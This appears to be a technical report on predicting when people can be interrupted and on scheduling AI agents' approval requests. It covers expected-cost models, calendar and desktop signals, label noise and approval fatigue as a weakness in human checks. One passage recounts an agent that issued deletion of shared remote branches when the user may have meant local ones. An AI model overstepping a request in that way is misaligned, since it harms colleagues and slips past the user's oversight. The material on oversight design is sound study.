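# Predicting when a person can be interrupted, and timing an AI agent's requests for approval

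## Interruptibility, approval requests and why timing matters

Interruptibility (spelled "interruptability" in older papers) is how acceptable an interruption is to a person at a given moment. It varies a great deal within a day. A message that hardly bothers someone who has just hung up the phone can annoy the same person halfway through a difficult paragraph. Since the late 1990s, researchers, notably Eric Horvitz's group at Microsoft Research, have built statistical models that estimate interruptibility from indirect evidence such as calendar entries, the program on the screen and whether the person is typing. These models were originally meant to delay email alerts and phone calls until a better time.

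These models could also be used to time approval requests from AI agents. An agent here is a program, built on a language model, that carries out tasks of many steps by itself, such as running commands, editing files and sending messages. Some of those steps can do damage, so agents commonly stop and ask the user to approve them first. Each agent stops when it reaches such a step, regardless of what the user is doing, and many users now run several agents at once. A scheduler is the component that decides when the user sees a waiting request, but not whether the agent may act.

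An approval request gives someone the chance to refuse, so its timing should depend on more than when an interruption would bother the person least. That criterion is almost enough for email. But a relaxed person may either read an approval request carefully or approve it without doing so, and an estimate of interruptibility does not distinguish between the two.

### One working day

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that people who use its programming agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, half of an ordinary working week. A developer might start an agent at nine in the morning, ask it to tidy up a code repository and get on with other things.

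At 9:40, an agent asks for permission to run a set of tests while the developer is presenting in a meeting. The developer doesn't check the request until the meeting ends at 10:30, so the agent sits idle for fifty minutes waiting for a decision that takes a few seconds. At 11:15, the agent asks to change a configuration file while the developer is writing a design document. The developer answers at once, which avoids a delay for the agent, but then forgets the sentence they were writing and has to reread the page to pick up the argument again.

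The third request comes at 12:25, when the developer has just sent off the document and has nothing on the calendar until two. Any reasonable model would choose this moment to interrupt. The agent is asking to delete a batch of old branches (parallel versions of the code in which people try out changes), some of them on a server that colleagues share. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar real case, in which a user asked an agent to clean up old branches and it issued a delete for remote ones, though the user may have meant only the local copies. A developer thinking about lunch could easily approve such a deletion.

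Bounded deferral is a simple scheduling policy that holds a message until the person seems free, but never longer than a fixed limit. With a twenty-minute limit, the 9:40 request would have appeared at 10:00, still during the meeting. With a one-hour limit, it would have waited until the meeting ended, as it actually did. Neither limit would have helped with the request about the branches, because the developer was already free when it arrived.

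### The expected cost of interruption

A scheduler cannot observe directly that someone is busy. It has evidence, and from the evidence a model can estimate how probable each state is. The expected cost of interruption (ECI) is the cost of interrupting a person in each possible state, weighted by the estimated probability of that state. Horvitz and Apacible (2003), in *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption*, write it as a sum:

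ECI = Σⱼ p(Aⱼ | E) × u(D, Aⱼ)

Here A₁, A₂ and so on are the states the person might be in, E is the evidence, p(Aⱼ | E) is the probability of state Aⱼ given that evidence, and u(D, Aⱼ) is the cost of disruption D to a person in that state. They expressed the cost as the dollar amount the person would pay to avoid the disruption, and reported that users were comfortable giving such figures.

The smallest useful version has two states. Take a model like BusyBody, a Microsoft tool that, as Ross explains in *How Much is Your Time Worth?*, learned from its users' own reports of how busy they were. Suppose, purely as an example, that interrupting a busy person costs one dollar and interrupting a free person costs nothing. If the model gives a 0.7 chance of busy, then

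ECI = 0.7 × $1 + 0.3 × $0 = $0.70.

If the person closes a file and starts switching between windows, the model might lower the probability that they are busy to 0.2, and the expected cost would fall to 20 cents.

Horvitz and Apacible also describe a system with finer distinctions. It had about fifteen states, including high-focus solo work, conversation in the office, driving and sleeping. The cost of an interruption depended on its form as well as on the person's state. A phone call cost the most, and a small silent thumbnail on the screen cost the least. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a person is in focused work with probability 0.6, in conversation with probability 0.3 and free with probability 0.1. If a full alert with a chime costs $2, $1 and nothing in those states, its expected cost is $1.50. If a silent thumbnail costs 40 cents, 10 cents and nothing, its expected cost is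 27 cents. A scheduler can therefore lower the expected cost by changing the form of a request without delaying it, though the agent will be kept waiting if nobody notices the thumbnail.

In their experiments, Horvitz and Apacible dropped the named states and had the model infer directly whether the cost of interruption was low, medium or high, which left the arithmetic unchanged. They also added forecasts, such as the time until the person would enter a low-cost period lasting at least five minutes. Bounded deferral could use such a forecast to avoid holding a request when no low-cost period is expected before the time limit.

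The dollar amounts in the formula are what people say they would pay, not a measurement of the work they lose. The probabilities are only as good as the labels the model learns from, which are records of how interruptible someone was at particular times. One common way to collect labels is experience sampling, which means asking people at intervals during the day about their current state. Some answers will be wrong, if only because a busy person clicks whatever dismisses the question, and these errors are called label noise. A model's accuracy also means little without the base rate, which is the accuracy obtained by always guessing the most common label. If someone is busy 80 percent of the time, a program that always answers "busy" is right 80 percent of the time but useless for scheduling.

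### What the agent is waiting for

An approval request is a message in which an agent asks a person to allow or refuse a specific action before taking it. Claude Code, for example, asks by default before it runs a command or modifies a file, according to Anthropic. The software shows the user the proposed action and holds it until the user answers. Users can also set standing rules that always allow certain kinds of action.

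Users can also avoid most approval requests by running the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do little harm, or by turning off permission prompts altogether. The newer "auto mode" hands most approvals to a second model, which blocks actions it classifies as dangerous and directs the agent to find a safer way. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent stops and the software prompts the user. These requests would be rarer than the default ones and probably more worth reading.

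An ordinary notification, such as an email alert, can usually go unanswered for an hour or get only a careless glance without causing harm. An approval request, however, stops work until somebody answers, and the answer has consequences.

A clarifying question also stops work, and it can look much like an approval request on the screen. The agent is asking for missing information, such as which of two date formats to use or which customer the user meant. Such questions are common. TechRadar's *Anthropic claims half of its agent tool calls are to do with software engineering* reports that Claude pauses to clarify details more often than people interrupt it. Hasty answers are riskier for approval requests, which serve as a check on the agent, because they remove that safeguard, sometimes just before an action that nobody can undo. If a user answers a clarifying question too quickly, the result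 may be a report with the wrong dates, which the user will probably notice and can correct. A scheduler that put both kinds of message in one queue and was judged by how quickly people answered would not account for this difference.

### Disruption and idle time

A badly timed approval request can break the person's concentration and delay the agent. Researchers have studied the first effect for longer. *What Makes Interruptions Disruptive?*, a 1989 laboratory study by Tony Gillie and Donald Broadbent, found that a longer interruption was not necessarily more disruptive. The interruption's complexity and its similarity to the main task mattered more. This suggests that approval requests can be disruptive even though they take only seconds to answer, because a developer who stops writing code to judge a different piece of code faces an interruption that is similar to the main task and often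 complex.

Interruptions disrupt office work well after they end. For *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks* (2007), Shamsi Iqbal and Eric Horvitz logged how people suspended and resumed work on their own computers, along with incoming email and instant-message alerts. After an alert, people spent nearly ten minutes on average on other things, then another ten to fifteen getting back to focused work on the task they had left. These times don't transfer directly to an agent's approval requests, because an email alert leads into an inbox full of other things to read, whereas a person can answer an approval request with one click and go straight back to work. But a one-click answer also involves the least checking, so a request that someone reviews properly may disrupt their work more than this comparison suggests.

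Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied Anthropic's workforce in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* and concluded that human attention has become the bottleneck for what agents produce. By August 2026, the agents that employees directed interactively were working six hours for every hour their human colleagues worked. Yet Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that about 80 percent of the elapsed time in Claude sessions was spent waiting for a person, in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, whose title is one employee's description of the job.

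The 80 percent figure is a poor estimate of how much time a scheduler could save. 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese account of the study, describes the waiting as time in which agents needed instructions, confirmation of a result or a next step. That includes time when an agent had finished its job and was waiting for another, which better-timed approval requests would not have reduced.

It is also unclear from either account whether waiting time includes nights, which could change the share greatly. If an agent works for two hours and waits for one, waiting makes up a third of the session. If the user then leaves the session open overnight, for fifteen more hours, the share rises to 89 percent, though nobody's timing has got worse. According to Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026), the study excluded waits of more than thirty minutes when counting agent working hours, but that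 rule was used for the six-to-one figure and may not apply to the 80 percent.

An idle agent may not be a problem. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the study never addresses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. When an agent waits, the user gets its result later, and sometimes nobody needs the result until the next day. Where one person supervises many agents, some must wait anyway, because a scheduler can reorder the queue but cannot give that person more attention.

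The order of requests does matter, though, and agents are bad at judging it. Hochstein quotes an Anthropic engineer who compared them to children who raise the alarm in the same tone whether they need a juice box opened or have cut a finger and are bleeding. Hochstein's explanation is that the agents have no good model of the engineer's goals and current state, so they cannot judge when to compete for attention. Some employees have already built an agent that triages requests from other agents, which is a rudimentary scheduler, at least for urgency.

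### Minding, approving and catching

So far, "a good moment" has meant one when the person does not much mind being interrupted, which is all that the expected cost of interruption measures. How likely the person is to say yes is a separate quantity, usually measured by the approval rate, the share of all requests that the person approves. By Anthropic's count, Claude Code users accept 93 percent of permission prompts. A third quantity, the catch rate, is the share of bad requests (those that should be refused) that the person refuses.

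The approval rate does not show the catch rate, which is the share of bad requests a person refuses. For example, two developers might each review 100 requests, five of which should be refused, and approve 93. The first refuses all five bad requests and two harmless ones, for a catch rate of 100 percent. The second refuses seven harmless requests and approves all five bad ones, for a catch rate of zero. A high approval rate may mean that the agent behaves well, or that the developer has approval fatigue and pays less attention to requests after approving many.

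The best moment can likewise differ for each quantity. In the working day above, the developer minded an interruption least at 12:25. They may have been most likely to say yes during the meeting, if they had glanced at the screen and wanted the box gone. They might have reviewed the branches most carefully in the middle of work on the repository, when the branch names were fresh in mind but an interruption would have been most annoying. These are guesses about one invented person, but a scheduler that learns only from how much people mind being interrupted could not find out whether they are right.

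The catch rate is the hardest of these quantities to observe, because requests that should be refused are rare and unlabeled. If one request in a thousand is bad, a developer who answers twenty a day sees a bad one about every ten working weeks, and may never learn which it was. Testers can estimate the rate by planting test requests, which are harmless but look like ones that should be refused, and counting how often people refuse them.

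## Choosing which calendar and desktop signals to record

Most of the evidence a scheduler can use comes from the calendar and computer that office workers already have open all day. The models in this section use it to predict how much a person minds an interruption, not how carefully they would review a request.

### What the two sources offer

An online calendar gives the start and end of each meeting, which show whether one is in progress and how much time remains. It also lists the subject, location, organizer, invitees and the user's reply (accepted, tentative or missing). Coordinate, the forecasting service that Horvitz, Koch and colleagues describe in their 2002 paper *Coordinate*, also used the entries to record whether a meeting recurred and whether the user's attendance was required or optional. It looked up the other invitees in the company directory to determine whether they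 were the user's peers, managers or direct reports.

Desktop activity changes from second to second. Horvitz and Apacible logged which application was in focus and whether the user was typing, clicking or moving the mouse. Their software used these events to detect patterns, such as switching among several applications within fifteen seconds, and signs that a task had just ended, such as a sent message or a closed file.

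Signs that a person has finished a piece of work are worth logging because an interruption between two pieces of work is usually less disruptive than one in the middle. Iqbal and Bailey (2006), in *Leveraging Characteristics of Task Structure to Predict the Cost of Interruption*, tried to predict at which of these boundaries an interruption is least disruptive. They interrupted twelve people who were editing videos, planning routes and correcting documents, and timed how long each person took to make their first action back in the original task. The delay depended mainly on how deep the boundary lay in the hierarchy of subtasks, how much the person had to keep in mind across it and how hard the next step was. A model with these three inputs classified interruptions at the boundaries as low, medium or high in disruption with 63 percent accuracy.

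On new tasks with twelve new people, accuracy fell to 53 percent. That is about six points above the base rate of 47 percent, though Iqbal and Bailey compare it with 33 percent for chance. They also had to write out the structure of every task by hand. A scheduler for ordinary office work has no such descriptions, so it can only treat a sent message or a closed file as a weak hint.

### Estimating attendance before cost

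A calendar records plans, but people skip meetings, block out hours so that colleagues won't book them, and do concentrated work they never schedule. The developer in the earlier example was writing a design document at 11:15 with nothing on the calendar. The field study *The calendar as a sensor* (Lovett, O'Neill and colleagues, 2010) found that genuine events were hidden by reminders and placeholders, entries for events that never take place. Combining the calendar with social-network and location data gave a much better picture, but a scheduler that did the same would have to track where people go.

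Coordinate handles skipped meetings by estimating attendance first and cost second:

ECI = p(attend | E) × Σᵢ p(cᵢ | E) cᵢ + (1 − p(attend | E)) × c_d

The evidence E includes the appointment's properties, the time of day and the day of the week. Each cᵢ is the cost of interrupting the user in a meeting of low, medium or high interruptibility, and c_d is the default cost at that hour if the user is not in the meeting.

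Suppose an interruption costs $3 on average during a certain kind of meeting and 50 cents otherwise. If the user's manager sent the invitation and the probability that the user attends is 0.9, the expected cost is $2.75. If the invitation came through a mailing list and the probability is 0.1, the expected cost is 75 cents. A scheduler that assumed the user attended every meeting on the calendar would use $3 in both cases, and might hold a request for an hour while the user was at their desk and free to answer it.

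Horvitz and colleagues tested Coordinate on one person's calendar, which held 659 appointments over six months. The owner had attended 64 percent of them. They trained the model on the first 559 appointments and used it to predict the last 100. It predicted attendance correctly 92 percent of the time and the level of interruptibility 81 percent of the time, compared with a base rate of about 50 percent for interruptibility.

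Testing on later appointments resembles real use fairly well, although a weekly meeting can appear in both the training and test data, which makes prediction easier. With 100 test cases, sampling error alone is about five percentage points either way for attendance and eight for interruptibility. The most useful predictors of attendance included whether the invitation went through a mailing list, the meeting's length, the user's reply and whether the meeting recurred.

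Coordinate also generated draft attendance labels, which the user could correct. If the computer was active for much of a scheduled meeting, the software labeled the user as absent. This rule was reasonable in 2002, but today it would mark someone on a video call as absent.

Sometimes it is better to ask the user directly. *Bayesphone* (Horvitz, Koch and colleagues, 2005) used the same two estimates to decide whether a mobile phone should ring. Before a meeting, the phone could ask its owner whether they would attend, but only if the benefit of having the answer was likely to outweigh the disruption of the question.

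For example, suppose the owner has a 50% chance of attending the meeting, and an interruption costs $3 in the meeting and 50 cents outside it, for an expected cost of $1.75. Sending a call to voicemail costs $1, so without an answer from the owner, the phone sends calls to voicemail. Two calls will probably come in during the hour, for a total of $2. That total stays the same if the owner says they will attend, but if they say they won't, both calls ring through and the total falls to $1. Asking therefore lowers the expected cost from $2 to $1.50, so it is worthwhile only if the question costs the owner less than 50 cents. A scheduler for approval requests could make the same calculation, replacing the cost of voicemail with that of an idle agent.

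There is little evidence on how well this works in practice. Two members of the team used Bayesphone for four months and reported that it performed well overall, but Horvitz and colleagues did not formally validate it. The accuracies they give, 0.92 and 0.81, match Coordinate's and evidently come from the same appointments, so they do not confirm the earlier result.

### What each signal added in the Interruption Workbench

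Coordinate's meeting models are of little use between meetings. The most detailed early evidence for those hours comes from the Interruption Workbench, a tool that Horvitz and Apacible built for their 2003 experiments. It logged two people in their offices for five hours each, in one-hour sessions, while a microphone picked up conversation and a camera tracked whether the person was facing the screen. Both people later watched video of their sessions and marked when the cost of interruption was low, medium or high. Each two-second segment counted as one case. The model was trained on a random 85 percent of the cases and tested on the rest. The table gives the share of test cases that each version classified correctly.

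| Signals | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| None (base rate) | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| Calendar | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Microphone and camera | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Desktop | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Desktop and calendar | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Desktop, microphone and camera | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| All | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Desktop events provided most of the information. For the first person, the calendar alone was no better than a constant guess, though this version used only a few facts about each meeting and the sessions took place in the office. But adding the calendar to desktop events improved accuracy as much as adding the microphone and camera together. A scheduler without a microphone or camera would have lost four points of accuracy for the first person and one for the second, which seems a small loss in exchange for not recording sound and video at work.

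The model predicted the time until the next low-cost period as one of five ranges, from under a minute to over fifteen minutes. Its accuracy was 0.61 for the first person, against a base rate of 0.35, but for the second it was 0.69, only slightly above the base rate of 0.65.

All these figures probably overstate the model's performance because the cases were split at random. The first person's 9,384 cases contain only 202 changes of state, so stretches at one level averaged about 46 cases, or a minute and a half. A random split scatters each stretch across the training and test sets. About 98 percent of test cases have at least one immediate neighbor, two seconds away, in the training set, and that neighbor usually has the same label, window in focus and typing pattern.

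A program that copied the label from two seconds earlier would be right about 98 percent of the time for the first person and about 88 percent for the second, whose state changed 926 times in 8,048 cases. The model's accuracy of 73 percent is far below that, so it was not just copying. But it was tested on moments from the same hours it was trained on, whereas a scheduler has to make predictions for a new day. Testing it on whole days left out of the training data would be better.

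The models also failed to transfer between people. The model trained on the first person scored 0.28 on the second, and the model trained on the second scored 0.32 on the first. Both scores are below the base rates of 0.37 and 0.53. Models that used only desktop events did slightly better, at 0.39 and 0.35.

A pooled model trained on data from these two people and a third scored 0.55 on the first person and 0.66 on the second. Horvitz and Apacible write that the pooled model did not match the personal ones, but 0.66 is higher than the 0.64 that the second person's own model scored. The pooled model had learned from other moments in the same people's sessions, so these scores don't measure how well it would work for someone new.

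### Office sensors and programmers

James Fogarty's group at Carnegie Mellon University studied more people and collected labels by experience sampling. For *Predicting Human Interruptibility with Sensors* (2005), Fogarty, Hudson and colleagues recorded 602 hours of audio and video in the offices of four university administrators. They then went through the recordings by hand, noting what simple sensors would have detected, such as talking or typing.

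A model using these simulated sensors distinguished the least interruptible moments from all others with 82.4 percent accuracy, against a base rate of 68 percent. People who watched the recordings and made the same judgment reached 76.9 percent. Even with a view of the office, they were wrong nearly a quarter of the time, and a scheduler that uses only keystrokes and appointments will also make many mistakes.

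Fogarty, Hudson and Lai (2004), in *Examining the Robustness of Sensor-Based Statistical Models of Human Interruptibility*, replaced the hand coding with real sensors in the offices of ten employees at a corporate research laboratory. The sensors covered talking, movement, the door, the telephone and computer activity. The model's overall accuracy was 79.5 percent, against a base rate of 70.1 percent, but it identified only 135 (46 percent) of the 292 times when people reported being highly non-interruptible. A scheduler relying on it would have let requests through at the other 157.

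The most useful signals varied with the job. For two managers, the best signal was whether the phone had been off the hook in the last fifteen seconds, and their model was 87.7 percent accurate. For five researchers who spent much of their time programming, the best signal was talking, followed by mouse activity in the programming environment, and their model was 81.1 percent accurate. Removing the microphone lowered accuracy by six percentage points for the managers and two for the researchers. Removing it made no difference for three interns in shared offices, where noise might have come from someone else.

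In a version close to what a scheduler could use today, Fogarty and colleagues limited a model for four of the researchers to their computer activity and the laptop's built-in microphone. The model used no microphone signal. Its accuracy was 76.8 percent, against a base rate of 68.3 percent. By the published counts, it caught 47 of 122 highly non-interruptible moments, or 39 percent, and raised 14 false alarms. Desktop activity alone can therefore identify some bad moments fairly reliably, but a log that shows no sign of a bad moment is weak evidence that a person is free.

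These researchers were *more* interruptible when they had typed at least 60 characters in the last fifteen seconds. Programmers in a later laboratory study showed nearly the opposite. *Examining Task Engagement in Sensor-Based Statistical Models of Human Interruptibility* (Fogarty, Ko and colleagues, 2005) describes an experiment in which twenty people repaired and extended a small paint program and were interrupted about every three minutes with a multiplication problem. Participants could put off the problem, and the researchers used the delay to measure interruptibility. It averaged about two seconds when people were interruptible, seven when they were engaged and 43 when deeply engaged.

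Some of the longest delays came after a programmer had pasted in a large block of code and wanted to finish adapting it first. Recent editing was the strongest single signal. People who had changed the text more than once in the past fifteen seconds were interruptible 43 percent of the time, compared with 58.5 percent overall. People who had just switched away from the programming environment were also less interruptible, perhaps because they were testing the program or looking something up. The full model was right 71.8 percent of the time, while always predicting "interruptible" would have been right 58.5 percent of the time.

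The two findings about typing are compatible if the researchers' fast typing was mostly email or chat, though Fogarty and colleagues do not establish that. Either way, a scheduler should count typing in a code editor separately from typing elsewhere. It should also treat window switching with caution, because a burst of switching can mean that someone has finished a task or is in the middle of testing it. A developer who leaves most of the coding to agents edits less by hand, so code editing, the best signal in 2005, may now be missing during hard thinking such as reviewing an agent's changes, which can produce hardly any keystrokes.

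A new user's model can start with other people's data, even though transfer between the two people in the Interruption Workbench was poor. Fogarty and colleagues added the managers' reports to the researchers' training data at one-fifth weight. This improved the early predictions, but the advantage disappeared as the researchers' own data accumulated.

### Prediction with language models

Most of these results come from naive Bayes classifiers and small Bayesian networks, which could barely use a meeting's subject line or the contents of a window. Current language models can interpret both, so they could make more accurate predictions. The older results are still useful evidence of which signals help predict whether someone can be interrupted.

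Recent work still uses many of the same signals. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025) describes a system that withholds an AI assistant's code suggestions when a developer is typing rapidly, making frequent corrections or running into many errors. Unlike a badly timed suggestion, which a system can drop with little harm, an approval request has to reach the person eventually.

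The decision may not need a language model. A scheduler has to update its estimate every few seconds, and a large model adds delay and expense each time. *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?* (2026) examines this question for agents that offer help unasked. The approach turns the data into a graph and trains an encoder, a neural network that converts its input into a compact numerical form. The evaluation covers both speed and decisions.

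On ProactiveAgent, one of its two datasets, a reward model (a model trained to score outputs) judges the results. The score therefore measures agreement with that model, and a person at work may react differently. Choosing when to offer help is also a different problem from choosing when to deliver a request that is already holding up an agent. Progress on timing offers of help does not directly show how accurately a current model could predict one person's interruptibility on a new day, which is the figure a scheduler's designer needs.

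### What to leave out

Window titles are the clearest candidate to leave out, because they can contain a client's name, the subject of a private email or a medical search. Fogarty and colleagues logged the titles of all open windows in their office study, but the strongest desktop signals they describe depend only on the application and the amount of activity in it.

File names carry a similar risk, and they can also make a model worse. In the laboratory study by Fogarty and colleagues, one of the most predictive signals was switching between one particular file in the paint program and any other file. That signal would be useless in the next project. Meeting subjects are harder to rule out because they helped Coordinate predict interruptibility. A program on the user's own machine could reduce each subject to a broad category, such as "interview" or "status meeting", and discard the text.

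Local processing can protect other signals in the same way. In the office study, software on each person's computer analyzed the sound as it came in and stored only the times when noise began and ended. A scheduler could count keystrokes without recording which keys were pressed, and send out only its decision to deliver or hold a request. Horvitz and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in BestCom, a communication service where callers typically learned how the system would handle a call but not what the other person was doing.

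In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation also limits employers to recording personal data that is necessary for a stated purpose, so an employer would have to justify each signal. An employee's consent is rarely enough, because regulators doubt that people can freely refuse their employer. An employer would find it hard to defend a permanent archive of window titles when application names and activity counts provide most of the information needed to predict interruptibility.

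Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has also prohibited using AI to infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, but they count how a person types as biometric. Being busy is not an emotion, so estimating interruptibility appears to fall outside the ban. Using bursts of corrections to label someone "frustrated" would be much more likely to fall under it.

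The Act separately classes AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behavior, which brings further obligations. A scheduler that only times requests has a different purpose, but that could change if managers used its logs to compare how quickly people respond.

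## Collecting labels and measuring how wrong they are

Models learn to predict interruptibility from labeled examples, but nobody can observe interruptibility directly. Researchers have used four substitutes: a person's later judgment of a video, their answer to a question at the time, the price they put on being disturbed, and their behavior when something interrupts them. These do not all measure the same thing. *A Survey of Attention Management Systems in Ubiquitous Computing Environments* (2018) lists studies that equate interruptibility with mental workload, with attention to notifications, with availability for a task, or with a pause between activities. Two models of interruptibility can therefore give different predictions for the same person at the same time.

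### What each kind of label measures

In the Interruption Workbench experiments, people tagged video of their own work. They marked only the points where the cost of interruption changed, and the software filled in the labels in between. This method produces thousands of labels without disturbing anyone's work. But the labels record what people think afterwards, when they know how the work turned out, and small timing errors add up. One person's state changed about every 17 seconds, so marking each change five seconds late could mislabel up to 29 percent of that person's data.

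Someone else could label the video, but outsiders tend to overestimate how interruptible a person is. Fogarty and colleagues had 40 people, mostly students, watch short clips of four university administrators and rate how interruptible each one was, as if the rater were about to walk into the office. Raters judged the administrator more interruptible than the administrator had reported in 1,212 of 2,400 ratings on a five-point scale, and less interruptible in only 450. Fogarty and colleagues suggest that people who want to interrupt may be biased towards seeing others as available. The more confident raters were no more accurate.

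A pop-up question records a person's own opinion before they forget the moment. The answer measures how busy they feel, or are willing to say they are, just after the question has interrupted them.

Willingness to pay puts a price on interrupting someone in a given state, but does not identify the state. Horvitz and Apacible asked people for these amounts without testing whether they would actually pay them. Suppose someone says they would pay a dollar to avoid an interruption when busy, but would in fact pay only 50 cents. Every expected cost is then twice what it should be. The scheduler still ranks moments correctly, but it overestimates the cost of interrupting relative to the cost of leaving the agent idle. If the person has a 0.7 probability of being busy, it calculates an expected cost of 70 cents instead of 35, and holds a request even if the delay costs 50 cents. One person's prices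 also cannot be used for another. *Intelligent Notification Systems* (2017), a survey, describes research in which the cost of the same interruption varied between users.

Labels are easiest to collect from people's behavior. *Continual Prediction of Notification Attendance with Classical and Deep Network Approaches* (2017) used the reactions of 279 phone users to 446,268 notifications, and argues that self-reports may be biased because people may not realize when they actually react. But people can react quickly for reasons other than being interruptible. In *Investigating Episodes of Mobile Phone Activity as Indicators of Opportune Moments* (2011), Fischer, Greenhalgh and Benford sent 20 people about six notifications a day for two weeks. People who had just finished a call opened the notification after a median of 10 seconds, compared with 36 seconds at random times, but they did not rate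 the timing as significantly better.

People responded quickly partly because the phone was already in their hand. Some found the notification annoying because they were about to make another call. A scheduler trained on response time would learn to interrupt people as they hang up, which may mainly benefit the sender, as Fischer and colleagues note of their own method.

Labels from response time also depend on how many groups the researcher divides the delays into. In their experiment with programmers, Fogarty and colleagues used an algorithm to sort 475 delays into three groups, from interruptible to deeply engaged. When they set it to find two groups, the averages were about 3 and 27 seconds, and some delays from the middle group were placed with the longest ones. A programmer who took several seconds to respond could therefore be labeled "engaged" when there were three groups but fall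 in the least interruptible group when there were two.

### BusyBody's labels and results

*BusyBody* (Horvitz, Koch and Apacible, 2004) describes a program that ran on the user's own computer, where it asked the user for labels, trained a model on them and made predictions. At random times, up to an hourly limit the user chose, the program played a harp sound and showed a small palette. The palette had a green "Not Busy" button, a red "Busy" button and smaller buttons for reporting how long that state had lasted. If the user clicked nothing within 60 seconds, the palette disappeared and the program recorded the request as unanswered. An earlier version offered three choices (low, medium and high), but participants found two easier.

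Participants could define "busy" for themselves. The general guidance was to choose it when they would prefer to hold back messages for a while, even ones that might be important. Four people at Microsoft used the program for several weeks, with these results:

| Participant | Cases | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Program manager | 2,365 | 0.87 |
| Development team lead | 789 | 0.70 |
| First software developer | 1,449 | 0.85 |
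| Second software developer | 470 | 0.71 |

The published results give no base rates, so they do not show whether even the program manager's model did better than a constant guess.

A larger follow-up makes this a serious worry. Kapoor and Horvitz (2008), in *Experience Sampling for Building Predictive User Models*, tested versions of BusyBody on 37 people for two weeks. People who received training probes at random times answered "busy" 73 percent of the time on average, but the models for that group were 66 percent accurate. Kapoor and Horvitz do not compare the two figures. If the test probes, which also came at random, had the same mix of answers, always guessing "busy" would have been about seven percentage points more accurate than the models.

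The way Horvitz and colleagues tested BusyBody adds more doubt. They tested it on a random fifth of each person's cases. For the second developer that is about 94 cases, which gives a sampling error of about nine percentage points either way. The program manager's 2,365 cases, spread over six weeks, would come to nearly 80 per working day, far more than most people would answer one by one. Some may have come from the buttons for reporting longer periods, though the paper does not say so. If one click produced several cases, the random split would have inflated the accuracy, as it probably did for the Interruption Workbench.

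### What happens to unanswered probes

Horvitz and colleagues counted an unanswered probe as "busy" if the person was using the computer or talking at the time. This is a reasonable guess, since people who ignore a question often are busy, but it mislabels a free person who didn't notice the palette.

Suppose BusyBody sends someone 100 probes, 60 while they are free and 40 while they are busy. They leave 6 of the 60 unanswered, perhaps because the sound is off and they are looking at a second screen, and those 6 are wrongly labeled "busy". The 40 busy moments are labeled correctly whether the person clicks or not. Of the 46 "busy" labels, 6 are therefore wrong, or 13 percent. A model that always predicts the person's true state would match only 94 of the 100 labels, so its measured accuracy would be 94 percent.

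A worse model could score higher. If the person misses probes mainly while watching training videos, a model can learn to classify those moments as busy and match all 100 labels. A scheduler using that model would hold requests while the person was free to answer them. The test would not reveal the mistake, because the same rule produced both the training and test labels.

Discarding unanswered probes can produce an even larger error. Suppose the same person also ignores 20 of the 40 probes that arrive while they are busy. Without the 26 unanswered probes, 54 "free" and 20 "busy" labels remain, so the person seems to be busy 27 percent of the time, when the true figure is 40 percent. BusyBody's rule gives 46 percent, which is closer. Which rule is better depends on how often people ignore probes in each state, and Horvitz and colleagues do not report how many probes went unanswered.

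Fogarty and colleagues used a similar rule but, unlike BusyBody, had video recordings to check it against. The administrators in their study heard 672 spoken prompts and failed to answer 54 within 30 seconds. The recordings showed that the person was on the phone or had a visitor in the vast majority of those cases, so they labeled all 54 "highly non-interruptible". These make up a quarter of the 215 labels in that category, but probably few of them are wrong.

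### Other sources of label noise

Each probe is an interruption. In Kapoor and Horvitz's study, the random-probe group rated BusyBody 7.4 out of 10 for annoyance, and one participant noticed that the probes annoyed them more when they were stressed. An irritated person may click "Busy" because of the probe rather than their work. Choosing better moments to probe reduces the burden, but it also changes which moments get labels.

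People also mean different things by "busy". Kapoor and Horvitz told participants to click "Busy" only if they would not stop immediately even for a message they knew to be urgent. By that definition, the 73 percent figure means that people would have put off urgent messages at nearly three-quarters of the random probes. That is hard to believe, so many participants probably kept using the word in its ordinary sense. The administrators in Fogarty's study had similar jobs, yet one chose the most interruptible rating for 31.5 percent of prompts and another for 6.6 percent. Their days may have differed, or they may have used the scale differently. A personal model can still work if the person uses an unusual definition consistently, but a model trained on several people's labels mixes their definitions.

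Answers can also depend on who is asking, and a probe has no real sender, so the person has to imagine one. According to *Continual Prediction of Notification Attendance with Classical and Deep Network Approaches*, an earlier analysis of 474 self-reports found that people click on notifications promptly mainly because the sender is important or the content is important, urgent or useful. Someone who is too busy for a newsletter may be free for their manager. Who will see the answers may also matter, since an employee who expects a manager to read the log has a reason to click "Busy". The BusyBody participants worked for the same company as the researchers, but neither BusyBody paper measures whether this affected their answers.

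Missing answers do the most damage when they are concentrated in the busiest moments. In *Never miss a beep*, Reiter and Schoedel (2023) tried to predict which of 26,750 questionnaires, sent to the phones of 592 people, would be answered. They succeeded, so the missing answers were not purely random. The best predictors were people's past response rates, followed by their surroundings, such as whether they were at home or at work.

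If missing answers depended only on recorded facts such as location, a researcher could correct for them, for example by giving more weight to answers from places where people often stayed silent. This correction does not work if people stay silent because they are busy, since how busy they were is the missing information.

The evidence on how often that happens is mixed. In *Eavesdropping on Missing Data* (Sun, Rhemtulla and Vazire, 2021), 228 students wore audio recorders for a week while answering up to four questionnaires a day. The recordings showed very little relation between what the students were doing and whether they missed a questionnaire. But Fogarty's administrators, who are closer to the people a scheduler would serve, mostly missed prompts during calls and visits.

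### Remedies and their limits

A researcher can estimate how consistent the labels are by collecting some of them twice. If each answer is wrong with probability e, independently of the other, two answers about the same moment disagree with probability 2e(1 − e). A disagreement rate of 18 percent implies that 10 percent of answers are wrong, and that a perfect model would match about 90 percent of them.

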